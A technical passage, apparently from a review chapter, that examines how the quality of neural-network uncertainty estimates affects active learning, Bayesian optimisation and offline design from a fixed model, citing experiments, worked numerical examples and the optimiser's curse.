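Results on a set of face photographs were more favourable. The methods predicted how old a person looks, starting with 100 labelled faces and adding 100 in each of ten rounds. Choosing faces by their true excess error gave a lower average error than random choice for all fourteen methods tested. For a deep ensemble, the error was 6.12 years, versus 6.32 with random choice. But the ensemble's own estimate of epistemic uncertainty did slightly better, at 6.09, and for ten of the fourteen methods, one of the method's own uncertainty scores gave a lower error than the true excess error did.

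Paplhám and colleagues also checked whether methods that do well on other tests of uncertainty choose better images to label. They ranked the methods on each task and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On CIFAR-10, the ranking for active learning correlated at 0.18 with the ranking for identifying excess error, and at 0.34 or 0.35 with the ranking for detecting unfamiliar images. On the other image collections, the median correlations were slightly negative. Doing well at detecting unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that a method will help in active learning.

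### What a label is worth

The reason even the true excess error can fail is that it describes the current model at one input, while a label affects the model everywhere. Expected error reduction measures this effect directly. Let $R(D)$ be the average error, over all the inputs the model will receive, after training on the data $D$. The score of a candidate $x$ is

$$\mathrm{EER}(x) = R(D) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[R(D \cup \{(x, y)\})\big]$$

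where the expectation is over the candidate's unknown label $y$. In words, one adds the candidate with each possible label, retrains each time, and averages the improvement. If only one more label is available, the candidate with the highest score is by definition the best choice.

Suppose a model has an excess error of 6.9 on a bizarre photograph, but only one in 10,000 future inputs resembles it. Labelling that photograph would reduce the average error by at most 0.0007. The model's excess error on an ordinary photograph is only 0.1, but 20% of future inputs resemble it, and labelling it would halve the error on all of them. That would reduce the average error by 0.01, about fourteen times as much.

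A label can also give information about the weights that hardly affects the predictions. BALD is the best score for choosing a single label if the goal is to learn about the weights, but some weights affect predictions only on rare inputs.

Paplhám and colleagues illustrated the difference with a one-dimensional regression problem in which they knew the true function, the noise and the data distribution. They marked the 20% of inputs that scored highest under each rule. Of the inputs marked under excess error or expected error reduction, at most 35% were marked under both.

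Expected error reduction is rarely practical for neural networks. With 10,000 candidates and three classes, choosing one candidate to label would take 30,000 rounds of training. The score also requires the true label probabilities. Nicholas Roy and Andrew McCallum, who proposed it in 2001, used the model's own predictions instead, so overconfidence still distorts the score. In the misread photograph, the networks give the correct label, "chicken", a probability of 0.1%. If a chicken label would reduce the average error by 0.01 and a dog label would change nothing, the true benefit is 0.01 but the estimated benefit is 0.00001.

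### An experiment that favours epistemic uncertainty

*Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a large advantage for what appears to be the same score that did badly on the image collections. The researchers trained a normalising flow, a generative model that can compute the probability of any image it might produce, on 64 by 64 pixel photographs from ImageNet, then used it to generate new images. Because the model can compute each image's probability under each class, Bayes' rule gives the exact class probabilities.

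One experiment compared three ways of choosing which inputs to label: at random, by entropy, and by the exact excess error under cross-entropy loss. Choosing by excess error took 47.8% fewer labels than choosing by entropy to reach the same accuracy partway through the experiment. With the same number of labels, it improved accuracy 1.6 times as much. It also consistently beat random choice.

The results probably differ partly because some images were more ambiguous than others. In the generated ImageNet images, the best possible classifier would be wrong only 4% of the time, so a label nearly always gives the network the information it needs. People disagree about many of the images in the collections of Paplhám and colleagues. Suppose people split 60% to 40% on an image, and the network gives the majority class 99%. The excess error is then about 1.2, which is high enough for the loop to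 select the image. But if the loop receives only the majority label, training on it pushes the network further towards certainty and increases the excess error, which reaches about 2.1 when the network gives the majority class 99.9%.

This would explain why the true excess error did worse with majority labels than with vote shares, which can correct such an image. It doesn't explain everything, because even with vote shares the true excess error was usually no better than random choice.

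The choice of baselines also matters, and Khorasani and colleagues tested neither margin sampling nor an ensemble. Entropy may be a weak baseline with as many classes as ImageNet has, because a network can clearly favour one class and still spread the remaining probability over hundreds of others. A network that gives one class 60% and divides the other 40% evenly among 999 classes has an entropy of about 3.4. If it split its probability evenly between two classes, the entropy would be only 0.69, although the network would be much less certain which class to predict. Margin sampling would choose the image with the even split, and it was the best standard score on the plankton images.

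The timing of the comparison may also have favoured excess error. In a second experiment, with generated pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals, choosing by excess error initially lowered accuracy, which then recovered. All three rules ended at about 97–98% accuracy. A comparison in the middle of the learning curve may miss such a dip, which an average over all rounds would include.

Ordinary scores did better than exact epistemic uncertainty in 79 comparisons, which is strong evidence against Khorasani and colleagues' description of exact epistemic uncertainty as an upper limit on what uncertainty-based active learning can achieve. Their result does show that separating ignorance from noise can save many labels compared with entropy when the labels are clear. But the exact values are not available in practice, and even a good estimate of excess error would not measure how many other predictions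 a label improves.

### Batches of near-duplicates

Scoring each input separately can also waste labels when the loop chooses many inputs at once, as it usually does to avoid retraining after every label. Two near-identical photographs get near-identical scores, so if one is at the top of the list, the other is probably next to it.

Suppose the pool contains a second copy of the disputed photograph, and a different person labels each copy. Each copy has a BALD score of 0.64. The first label shows which network is probably right, so the second adds only 0.04. The mutual information between both labels and the weights is therefore 0.68, whereas adding the two scores gives 1.27.

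Tsymbalov, Makarychev and colleagues (2019), in *Deeper Connections between Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes Speed-up Active Learning*, give an example with two input features, in which the five candidates with the highest variance all lay in the same corner. Their remedy uses the correlations between a network's predictions. They use Monte Carlo dropout to measure how the predictions at different inputs vary together. Treating these predictions as a Gaussian process, they can update the variance at every other candidate $x$ as soon as they have chosen a candidate $x'$:

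$$\sigma^2_{\text{new}}(x) = \sigma^2(x) - \frac{k(x, x')^2}{\sigma^2(x')}$$

Here $k(x, x')$ is the covariance between the two predictions. The update does not require the label of $x'$ or retraining. If two candidates each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, choosing one reduces the variance of the other to about 0.10. An unrelated candidate with a variance of 0.5 keeps that variance, so it is chosen next.

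One experiment used active learning to train a network that predicts the energy of small organic molecules, starting with 10,000 labelled molecules and adding 2,500 in each round. Choosing molecules by the plain variance of the dropout predictions was no better than choosing at random. With the Gaussian process, the network needed 7,500 additional molecules to reach a given error, compared with 15,000 for random choice. The Gaussian process method also did better overall than random choice and plain dropout on six regression datasets.

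Avoiding duplicates may not explain all of this. The Gaussian process also uses the existing training data, which raises the variance of candidates far from those data. The experiment changes both at once, so it shows that using dropout predictions better can help, but not which change was responsible.

Similar compounds in the same batch could also have contributed to the poor results on fluorine compounds. Even the smallest batch was 5% of the pool, and its compounds were chosen by their individual uncertainty, without checking how similar they were to each other.

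### Examples that the model can't learn

A model can stay uncertain about some inputs no matter how many similar examples the loop labels. In 2021, Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues studied this in visual question answering, where a model receives a picture and a question about it. Across five models and four datasets, a wide range of active learning methods did no better than choosing examples at random.

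They traced the failure to groups of examples that the methods kept choosing but the models did not learn. Some of these questions required reading text in the picture, and others required outside knowledge, such as facts about a pictured product. A person with the right knowledge would give the same answer each time, so the answers aren't noisy. The models' uncertainty was therefore epistemic by the usual definition, but the available labels could not reduce it.

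These examples cause the opposite problem to the misread photograph. The model is rightly uncertain about them, so a more accurate uncertainty estimate would still rank them highly. Expected error reduction would rank them low, because adding their labels barely changes the model's errors.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed such examples from the pool, active learning needed fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. But they identified these examples by first training a model on the whole labelled pool, which someone using active learning to save labels can't do.

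## What does poor uncertainty do to Bayesian optimisation?

Error bars that are too narrow can make Bayesian optimisation converge on a mediocre design, because the search skips promising candidates and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. The size of this effect in practice is less clear. In experiments, accurate predictions and the choice of where to search often matter at least as much as the quality of the error bars.

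### Expected improvement and upper confidence bound

Suppose higher values are better, the best value so far is $y^*$, and the surrogate predicts a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for a candidate. If the test returns more than $y^*$, the improvement is the difference, and otherwise it is zero. Expected improvement is the average of this quantity over the surrogate's prediction:

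$$\mathrm{EI} = (\mu - y^*)\,\Phi(z) + \sigma\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu - y^*}{\sigma}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $z$, and $\varphi(z)$ is that variable's density at $z$. Expected improvement would be the ideal score if the search stopped after the next test.

The upper confidence bound is simpler:

$$\mathrm{UCB} = \mu + \beta\sigma$$

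The user chooses $\beta$, which sets how much uncertainty counts.

### A good candidate that the search never tests

Suppose the best value so far is 1.0. Candidate A lies close to earlier tests, and candidate B lies in an unexplored region. The table shows their scores when B's error bar is correct and when it is three times too narrow.

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 1.0 | Expected improvement | UCB with $\beta = 2$ |
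|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.02 | 0.02 | 84% | 0.0217 | 1.06 |
| B, correct | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16% | 0.0250 | 1.30 |
| B, overconfident | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.00004 | 0.90 |

B probably won't beat 1.0, but if it does, the average margin will be 0.16, compared with 0.026 for A. Both rules therefore select B with the correct error bar, but they select A with the narrow one.

After testing A, the search moves to candidates near A. Each small improvement raises the best value so far and lowers B's score further. None of these tests shows that the error bar at B is wrong, so the mistake can last for the rest of the search. Overoptimistic predictions are easier to correct, because they lead the search to test the candidates they overrate.

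If a network's standard deviations are all a third of their true size, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 6 corrects every upper confidence bound score. Expected improvement has no such setting. With both error bars too narrow, A scores 0.0200 and B still scores 0.00004, so the search tests A unless someone rescales the error bars first.

No choice of $\beta$ can fix an error that differs between inputs. For example, suppose a candidate C has a mean of 0.75 and a correct standard deviation of 0.15. With $\beta = 2$ and correct standard deviations for both candidates, B scores 1.30 and C scores 1.05. If only B's standard deviation is wrong, at 0.1, then C has both the higher mean and the larger standard deviation, so it scores higher than B for every positive $\beta$. Testing one candidate like C before B uses up only one test, but a real search may have thousands of them.

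Even error bars that are wide enough are useless for exploration if every candidate has the same standard deviation. Both rules then choose the candidate with the highest mean, however large the standard deviation is, because exploration depends on differences in uncertainty between candidates.

### What too much uncertainty costs

Now suppose the correct standard deviation at B is 0.1, but the network's estimate is 0.3. The search will test B, although the true expected improvement is 0.00004 at B and 0.0217 at A. This wastes one test, but the result corrects the surrogate.

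Exaggerated uncertainty, unlike overconfidence, tends to correct itself, but the tests this takes can use up the whole budget. A search space with 20 inputs has about a million corners, so a few hundred tests can't rule out much of it. In *Scalable Neural Network-based Blackbox Optimization*, Koratikere and Leifsson (2025) name this over-exploration as one reason standard Bayesian optimisation struggles with many inputs.

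### Maximum likelihood can stop a Gaussian process from exploring

Gaussian processes can be overconfident too. Their parameters include the overall scale of the function's variation and the length-scale, which is the distance over which values stay correlated. People usually choose these parameters by maximum likelihood, which again gives a point estimate. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proved that expected improvement with such estimates may never find the optimum of some smooth functions, even with unlimited tests and no noise.

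The estimated scale after $n$ tests shows how this can happen. It is

$$\hat{v}_n = \frac{R_n^2}{n}$$

where $R_n^2$ measures how much variation the Gaussian process needs to explain the results. If the function were a random draw from the Gaussian process, $R_n^2$ would grow in proportion to $n$, and the ratio would settle at the correct scale. The functions in the theorem are smoother than such draws, so $R_n^2$ levels off and the estimated scale shrinks towards zero. The error bars then shrink everywhere, including in regions with no tests at all.

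Suppose $R_n^2$ levels off at 1, and in an untested region the standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat{v}_n}$ and the mean stays 0.3 below the best value so far. The expected improvement there is 0.029 after 10 tests, 0.00004 after 100 and about $4 \times 10^{-24}$ after 1,000. A candidate whose mean equals the best value so far has an expected improvement of $0.4\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and this falls much more slowly. The search can therefore keep choosing candidates of this kind forever.

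Expected improvement finds the optimum of every function smooth enough for the chosen Gaussian process if the parameters are fixed in advance. According to *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (2007), this also holds if the parameters are estimated from a first batch of tests and then kept fixed. Bull proposes other ways to estimate the parameters after every test that keep the guarantee.

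The theorem shows only that harmful functions exist, and Bull notes that expected improvement performs well in experiments. The guarantee for fixed parameters is also weak when there are many inputs. With $d$ inputs, Bull's bound on the regret (the gap between the best value found and the best possible) shrinks at best roughly like $n^{-1/d}$ after $n$ tests. With ten inputs, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many tests. Most searches stop after a few hundred tests, so the theory is little help in choosing a surrogate.

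### Neural surrogates against Gaussian processes

Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, compared a standard Gaussian process with six neural surrogates:

- **Hamiltonian Monte Carlo**, applied to all the weights.
- **Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo**, a cheaper and less accurate version that uses a few data points at a time.
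- **A deep ensemble** of five networks, each trained on a random 80% of the data.
- **The Laplace approximation**, in the version with a linearised network.
- **Deep kernel learning**, which fits a Gaussian process to features that a network learns.
- **An infinitely wide network**, which is mathematically a Gaussian process with a kernel derived from the network's architecture. It learns no features.

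The finite networks had three hidden layers of 128 units. The comparison used expected improvement throughout. It covered six standard test functions, six realistic problems and three problems with many inputs. The realistic problems included tuning the controller of a simulated lunar lander and setting the power and tilt of 15 mobile phone masts. On the standard and realistic problems, each surrogate had ten trials, each starting from different initial tests.

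No surrogate was best on most problems. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo roughly matched the Gaussian process on the standard functions, and it generally did better than approximations to the same posterior that need less computation. On the realistic problems, neural surrogates clearly outperformed the Gaussian process at planning pest control, while the Gaussian process did better on the lunar lander and phone mast problems.

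A network's settings also mattered, but not consistently. Li and colleagues searched 200 configurations of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo network for each of three problems. The best configuration greatly improved the results on pest control but barely changed them on the phone masts. Such a search is rarely practical, because each configuration needs its own optimisation runs and Bayesian optimisation is meant to save tests.

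### Why the ensembles did badly

Deep ensembles did consistently worse than the other surrogates on the standard functions, and on some functions they stopped improving at clearly lower values. Li and colleagues attribute this to the networks disagreeing too little. With little data, networks trained from different random starts ended up with similar weights, and the loss stayed fairly flat along the straight line between two networks' weights. With more data, the networks differed more.

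An ensemble of neural networks should be more uncertain when it has less training data, but in illustrative examples a smaller training set sometimes made it less uncertain. Standard optimisation benchmarks rarely exceed 600 tests, whereas CIFAR-10, on which ensembles do well, has 50,000 training images. Adding more networks to the ensemble made little difference on most problems.

A larger experiment supports this explanation. When Li and colleagues optimised a function with 200 inputs, starting with 2,000 tests and ending with 3,000, the ensemble did much better than it had with little data. But few people can afford 2,000 tests when each one is expensive.

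### Is the mean or the error bar to blame?

A surrogate can fail because its predictions are inaccurate or because its error bars are. Li and colleagues separated these causes by building hybrids that take the mean from one model and the standard deviation from another.

On problems with many inputs, the best combination was usually a neural network's mean with the Gaussian process's error bars. Combining an infinitely wide network's mean with a Gaussian process's error bars also beat the plain Gaussian process on a varied set of problems. This suggests that the networks' main advantage was better predictions, and that their error bars were often worse than the Gaussian process's.

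But on problems with few inputs, the Gaussian process did best with its own mean and error bars, so error bars that are good for one model aren't necessarily good for another. On the largest problem, which had more than 6,000 inputs, the infinitely wide network had both the better mean and the better error bars.

### Problems with many inputs

The infinitely wide network was the strongest surrogate on problems with many input variables. Li and colleagues explain this partly by how well its prior fits such functions. They drew 1,000 random inputs for each function and computed the log probability each model gave the outcomes. Higher values (closer to zero) are better.

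| Function | Inputs | Gaussian process | Infinitely wide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hartmann | 6 | −1,320 | −1,630 |
| Ackley | 10 | −1,464 | −1,824 |
| Ackley | 100 | −4,132 | −2,457 |
| Random neural network | 10 | −3,227 | −1,830 |
| Random neural network | 800 | −63,123 | −2,869 |

The last two rows are weaker evidence than the Ackley rows because random network functions favour a kernel derived from a network. However, the infinitely wide network also performed best on polynomials with many inputs, where it had no such advantage.

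The Gaussian process may also have had unsuitable settings. Its length-scale prior had a mean of 0.5, with every input scaled to run from 0 to 1. With 200 inputs, two random points are about 5.8 apart, or nearly twelve such length-scales, so their values are practically unrelated. Unless fitting produces a much longer length-scale, the error bar is almost the same at every untested point and can't guide exploration.

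A later remedy is to make the expected length-scale grow with the number of inputs. Koratikere and Leifsson used a Gaussian process with this change, and it beat the infinitely wide network on the Ackley and Rastrigin functions with 10, 25 and 50 inputs. The infinitely wide network did better on the Levy function. So the advantage Li and colleagues found for the infinitely wide network doesn't hold for every function with many inputs.

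Results on synthetic test functions may not carry over to real problems. *BOCoDe* (Yu, Hatterer and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 optimisation methods on 307 problems, 159 of them from engineering, with 25 runs of 250 tests each. On problems with a single goal and no constraints, a Gaussian process method designed for many inputs ranked near the bottom on synthetic functions but first on engineering problems and on tuning machine learning models. However, the differences between the six Gaussian process methods in this comparison weren't statistically significant on the engineering problems.

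### Error bars that grow in a straight line

*Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues, 2023) found more favourable results for the Laplace approximation. It matched or beat a tuned Gaussian process on two functions with two inputs each. The third task was to reproduce an image of a handwritten digit by choosing 784 pixel values. On this task, the Gaussian process did no better than random search, while the neural surrogates came close to the target within a few tests. A convolutional network, which is designed for images, gave more consistent results than a plain one.

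Li and colleagues got much weaker results from the same approximation, which did poorly on all three standard single-objective test functions. The choice of network may explain part of the disagreement, since the approximation did somewhat better when they switched to a smaller network like the one Kristiadi and colleagues used.

Kristiadi and colleagues also describe a failure caused by how ReLU networks extrapolate. Far from the data, both the mean and the standard deviation change linearly with distance, so the upper confidence bound, which is the mean plus $\beta$ standard deviations, does too. Suppose that in some direction the mean falls by 0.5 per unit of distance and the standard deviation grows by 0.3. With $\beta = 1$, the bound falls by 0.2 per unit and the search never goes far in that direction, but with $\beta = 2$ it rises by 0.1 per unit, so it has no maximum and the search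 favours points ever further from the data.

In classification, the growing standard deviation keeps confidence below 100%, but nothing similar limits the score in regression. Limiting the range of each input prevents the search from going to infinity, though it may go to the edge of the range instead. Kristiadi and colleagues recommend setting such limits and spreading the initial tests randomly within them, which reduces the problem somewhat. They also suggest keeping the search near the existing data, though this reduces exploration.

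### Uncertainty in the last layer only

Brunzema, Jordahn and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training*, use a surrogate that treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. If the earlier layers turn an input into features $\phi(x)$, and the last-layer weights have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\bar{w}$ and covariance $S$, the prediction has

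$$\text{mean } \bar{w}^\top \phi(x), \qquad \text{variance } \phi(x)^\top S\, \phi(x) + \sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise. Unlike the Laplace approximation, this method trains the features and the Gaussian together. When a new result arrives, it can update the last layer exactly with Bayes' rule. One version retrains the whole network only if the model gave the new result a low probability.

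This surrogate roughly matched Gaussian processes on standard test functions and did better on harder problems, including the pest control and lunar lander tasks and a random network function with 200 inputs. It worked especially well with Thompson sampling, which draws one set of weights from the distribution and tests the input that looks best under those weights. The random draws provide the exploration, but they vary too little if the distribution is too narrow.

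In the comparison by Brunzema and colleagues, deep ensembles were also among the strongest surrogates on the harder problems, unlike in Li and colleagues' results. Brunzema and colleagues chose one test at a time, while Li and colleagues chose up to 50 at once. This may not explain the difference, because Li and colleagues found that batch size mostly didn't change the ranking of the surrogates. Brunzema and colleagues also trained their ensembles differently, giving every network all of the data.

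Retraining a network from new random weights after a test can help exploration, as Brunzema and colleagues observed with their surrogate. Each restart can change which candidate ranks highest, so the search may leave a mediocre region even if the error bars are too narrow.

### TabPFN as a surrogate

*GIT-BO* (2025) uses TabPFN as the surrogate for problems with many inputs. TabPFN needs no retraining after each test, and each round it predicts a mean and a variance for thousands of random candidates at once.

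TabPFN's error bars look reasonable in at least one optimisation setting. *Meta-Black-Box Optimization with Bi-Space Landscape Analysis and Dual-Control Mechanism for SAEA* (2025) compared TabPFN with a Gaussian process on nine tasks with 30 inputs. Most of the true values at the chosen candidates lay within one standard deviation of TabPFN's predictions, while the Gaussian process was further off. For calibrated Gaussian predictions, about 68% would lie within that range. The values were averaged over several objectives, so the result doesn't show how good the error bars were for each one.

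Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a broader comparison in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization*. They took an evolutionary optimiser, which repeatedly combines and alters the best designs in a population. The original version uses a Gaussian process to choose which designs to test, and theirs uses TabPFN instead. They ran both versions on 29 functions, each with 10, 30 and 100 inputs. TabPFN gave significantly better final results in 71 of the 87 comparisons and significantly worse ones in two.

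The better results may have little to do with uncertainty. Han and colleagues attribute them mainly to TabPFN's predictions, which had lower errors in 86 of the 87 comparisons. But the optimiser also used the error bars, and the experiment replaced the predictions and error bars together, so their effects cannot be separated.

TabPFN did much worse on problems with constraints, in which a design must also meet certain requirements. It was significantly worse than a radial basis function model on eight of ten such problems and better on one. On complex functions, its predictions varied too little. For one problem, their range was only 1.6% of the true range, which makes it hard to tell acceptable designs from unacceptable ones.

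Prior-data fitted networks can also replace the acquisition function. Entropy search scores each possible test by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the optimum, and calculating that score normally requires slow simulations. *α-PFN* (2026) trains a network to predict the score directly. This method found designs about as good as those from the usual methods, and some versions ran more than 50 times faster. The network learned from functions drawn from a Gaussian process prior, so its scores depend on that prior's assumptions.

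### Language models as surrogates

A language model can serve as a surrogate if each design is written as text. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization*, Xiang, Xu and Lu (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and gave it an uncertain last layer like that of Brunzema and colleagues. They combined several fine-tuned versions and weighted each by how well it explained the results so far.

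On the pest control problem, this surrogate cut the cost from about 13.0 to 12.63 within 20 tests, while the same language model with a Laplace approximation needed more than 40. The surrogate reached a cost of about 12.5 after 100 tests, and a small ordinary network with an uncertain last layer took nearly 120 to reach the same cost. The surrogate also did well on four molecule searches, though on one of them an ensemble of language models converged about as quickly.

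Pretraining appears to account for much of the benefit, since a language model with random weights did poorly on one of the molecule searches. A much larger model, with 8 billion parameters, was only marginally better than GPT-2. The Gaussian process received a different description of each molecule, a list of its structural features, so its weaker results don't show that its error bars were worse. Each experiment had only five runs.

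### Exploring without the network's error bars

A search can also base its exploration on how often it has tried each region. Haddadnia, Chali and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space*, do this for part of a search through millions of molecules. They divide the molecules into groups with similar structures, and in each round they choose one group and test its most promising members. The score of group $k$ in round $t$ is

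$$\hat{\mu}_k + c\sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_k}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_k$ is the average reward from the group so far, $n_k$ is the number of rounds spent on it, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. In round 20, the added term is $2.4c$ for a group chosen once and $0.8c$ for one chosen ten times. This term can't become overconfident about a group that the search has hardly tried. In tests on libraries of millions of molecules, such rules worked better than exploring groups at random. Within each group, however, the method still relies on a network with a Laplace approximation.

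Koratikere and Leifsson do without uncertainty estimates entirely. For a problem with $d$ inputs, their method repeats these steps:

1. Train one ordinary network on all the results so far.
2. Generate thousands of variations of the best design, each of which changes about $\sqrt{d}$ of the inputs.
3. Select $d$ variations that are far from one another.
4. Test the one for which the network predicts the best value.
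5. Widen the range of the changes after three improvements in a row, and halve it after $d$ failures in a row. If the range becomes very small, start again from new random designs.

Steps 2 and 3 provide the exploration, so the network only has to rank a few dozen designs. The table shows the median regret over ten runs, after 500 tests with 10 inputs and 1,000 tests with 50 inputs. TuRBO and DYCORS, in the middle columns, also search mainly around the best design so far. TuRBO uses a Gaussian process with error bars, and DYCORS uses a radial basis function model without them.

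| Function | Inputs | Gaussian process | TuRBO | DYCORS | Network without error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley | 10 | 2.83 | 1.86 | 1.84 | 0.0007 |
| Ackley | 50 | 4.66 | 4.96 | 3.03 | 0.23 |
| Rastrigin | 10 | 39.9 | 24.4 | 41.3 | 7.1 |
| Rastrigin | 50 | 430 | 175 | 227 | 4.5 |
| Levy | 10 | 1.02 | 1.30 | 2.51 | 0.56 |
| Levy | 50 | 9.5 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 0.9 |

The network without error bars had the lowest median in every row. Neither TuRBO nor DYCORS was consistently better, which also suggests that error bars aren't decisive when a search stays close to its best design.

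The choice of test functions may have helped the method. Ackley and Rastrigin both have their optimum at the centre of the search space, and step 3 starts from the variation farthest from the edges. Rastrigin is also a sum of separate terms, one per input, so changing a few inputs at a time works well. The method still failed badly in some runs. Its worst run on Levy with 10 inputs ended with a regret of 13.9, compared with 1.3 for the worst run of an infinitely wide network.

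More accurate predictions can even make this kind of search worse. Han and colleagues replaced the radial basis function model with TabPFN in an optimiser for problems with 1,000 inputs. TabPFN had lower prediction errors in all ten of their accuracy tests, but the optimiser found significantly worse designs with it on all five problems.

On one of these problems, Han and colleagues compared the two models at increasing distances from the best known design. TabPFN's predictions stayed close to the average of the training data. The radial basis function model predicted better and better values farther from that design, far beyond any in the data. Han and colleagues suggest that these unrealistic predictions drew the search into new regions, where tests could correct them. A prediction near the average is reasonable where little is known, but it makes a search that ignores uncertainty unlikely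 to explore there.

Searching without error bars works best when something else provides the exploration and the budget allows hundreds of tests, enough to recover from bad choices. With only 20 or 30 tests, the search has little chance to widen its range or start again, so wrongly predicting poor results in a single promising region can determine the final outcome.

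## What happens when an optimiser searches a fixed network for high predictions?

When an optimiser searches a fixed network for the highest prediction, it tends to find inputs that the network overrates. Bayesian optimisation can correct such a mistake by testing the chosen design and refitting the surrogate, but in a search without new measurements, the overrated input becomes the final result. This happens when engineers design molecules or materials from old data alone, and when developers train a language model to score well with a network that predicts human preferences.

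### The optimiser's curse

Suppose 1,000 candidates all have the same true value, and the model's prediction for each has an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. For a candidate picked in advance, the prediction is right on average. But the optimiser picks the highest prediction, which here belongs to the candidate with the largest error. All $n$ errors lie below $zs$ with probability $\Phi(z)^n$. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest error, whose average is

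$$s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, the winner's prediction is too high by about $3.2s$, or 3.2 standard deviations, on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where people rank options by estimated value. With three equally good options, the estimate for the top-ranked one is too high by $0.85s$ on average.

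The curse grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching about $4.9s$ for a million. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short argument for an upper limit. For any $t > 0$, $e^{t \max_i e_i}$ is at most the sum of all the $e^{t e_i}$, which averages $n e^{t^2 s^2/2}$. The average maximum is therefore at most $\log n / t + t s^2/2$, and choosing $t$ to minimise this bound gives $s\sqrt{2\log n}$.

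The curse also weakens when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007) reported in a correction that if the true values of the three options lie $2s$ apart, the average disappointment falls to $0.21s$ and the highest estimate belongs to the best option 92% of the time.

The candidate with the highest prediction may still be the best available choice, even if that prediction is too high. If true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the top prediction among 1,000 is about 4.6 above average. Half of that is error, but no other candidate has a higher expected true value. The search goes wrong when the errors differ in size between candidates. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 90% of candidates that are familiar and 3 for the 10% that are unfamiliar. The table shows the average true value of the candidate that each rule selects.

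| Candidates | Highest prediction | Highest prediction after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

With 1,000 candidates, the highest prediction is about 7.9 and almost always belongs to an unfamiliar candidate whose true value is a tenth of that. A longer search therefore finds a worse candidate. The second rule first multiplies each prediction by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its error. This is the Bayesian remedy that Smith and Winkler recommend, with a prior mean of 0 and variance of 1 for the true values.

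An exact posterior average is free of the winner's curse if the prior is right. It is already conditioned on all the data used in the search, so selecting the highest average doesn't make that average too high. A maximum likelihood fit lacks this guarantee. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) use a case study of refugee matching to warn that the curse inflates estimates of a decision's benefits when those estimates come from a fitted model.

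### Why gradients make it worse

An optimiser that picks from a list can only exploit the errors that happen to be on it. Gradient ascent instead changes the input itself, by repeating

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla \hat f(x_k)$$

where $\hat f$ is the network's prediction and $\eta$ the step size. The gradient contains the slope of the true function plus the slope of the error, and the search climbs both.

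Suppose a design has $d$ switches, each set to $+1$ or $-1$, and none has any real effect. The fitted model gives each switch a small spurious weight, with a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt d$, so the error at a random setting has a standard deviation of $s$. The best of 1,000 random settings gets a prediction about $3.2s$ too high. But an optimiser can get the sign of every weight from a single gradient and set each switch to match, which makes the prediction about $0.8s\sqrt d$ too high. With 1,000 switches that is about $25s$, even though the error at a random setting still has a standard deviation of only $s$.

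Hein and colleagues used the same kind of search to adjust noise images until a classifier was 100% confident. Design problems have a further difficulty, because valid designs often fill only a small part of the input space. For example, most changes to a protein's sequence produce a protein that doesn't work, and a network trained mainly on working proteins has few examples of these failures to learn from.

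### Designing from old data

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, change the training so that the network gives lower predictions where the search is likely to go. Their conservative objective model minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(\hat f(x) - y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\hat f(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\Big)$$

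Here $D$ is the dataset and $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs that the search reaches. To sample from $\mu$, the method starts at designs in $D$ and takes 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current network. The first term is squared error. The second term lowers predictions at inputs from $\mu$ and raises them at inputs from $D$.

If the network could set every prediction independently, we could minimise this loss one input at a time. Setting the derivative to zero gives

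$$\hat f(x) = f(x) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(x)}{D(x)} - 1\right)$$

where $f(x)$ is the average outcome at $x$. An input that the search reaches three times as often as it occurs in the data loses $2\alpha$, and one that the search never reaches gains $\alpha$. The penalty thus depends on where the search goes, without any estimate of uncertainty. Where there are no data at all, only the network's smoothness and the choice of $\alpha$ stop the prediction from falling without limit. The method adjusts $\alpha$ during training to limit how far the average prediction at the search's inputs can exceed the average at the data.

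The final search starts from the best design in the data and also takes 50 steps, so it stays roughly in the region where training lowered the predictions. Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$ and under simplifying assumptions, predictions at the inputs the search reaches are not too high on average, though the prediction for a single design can still be too high.

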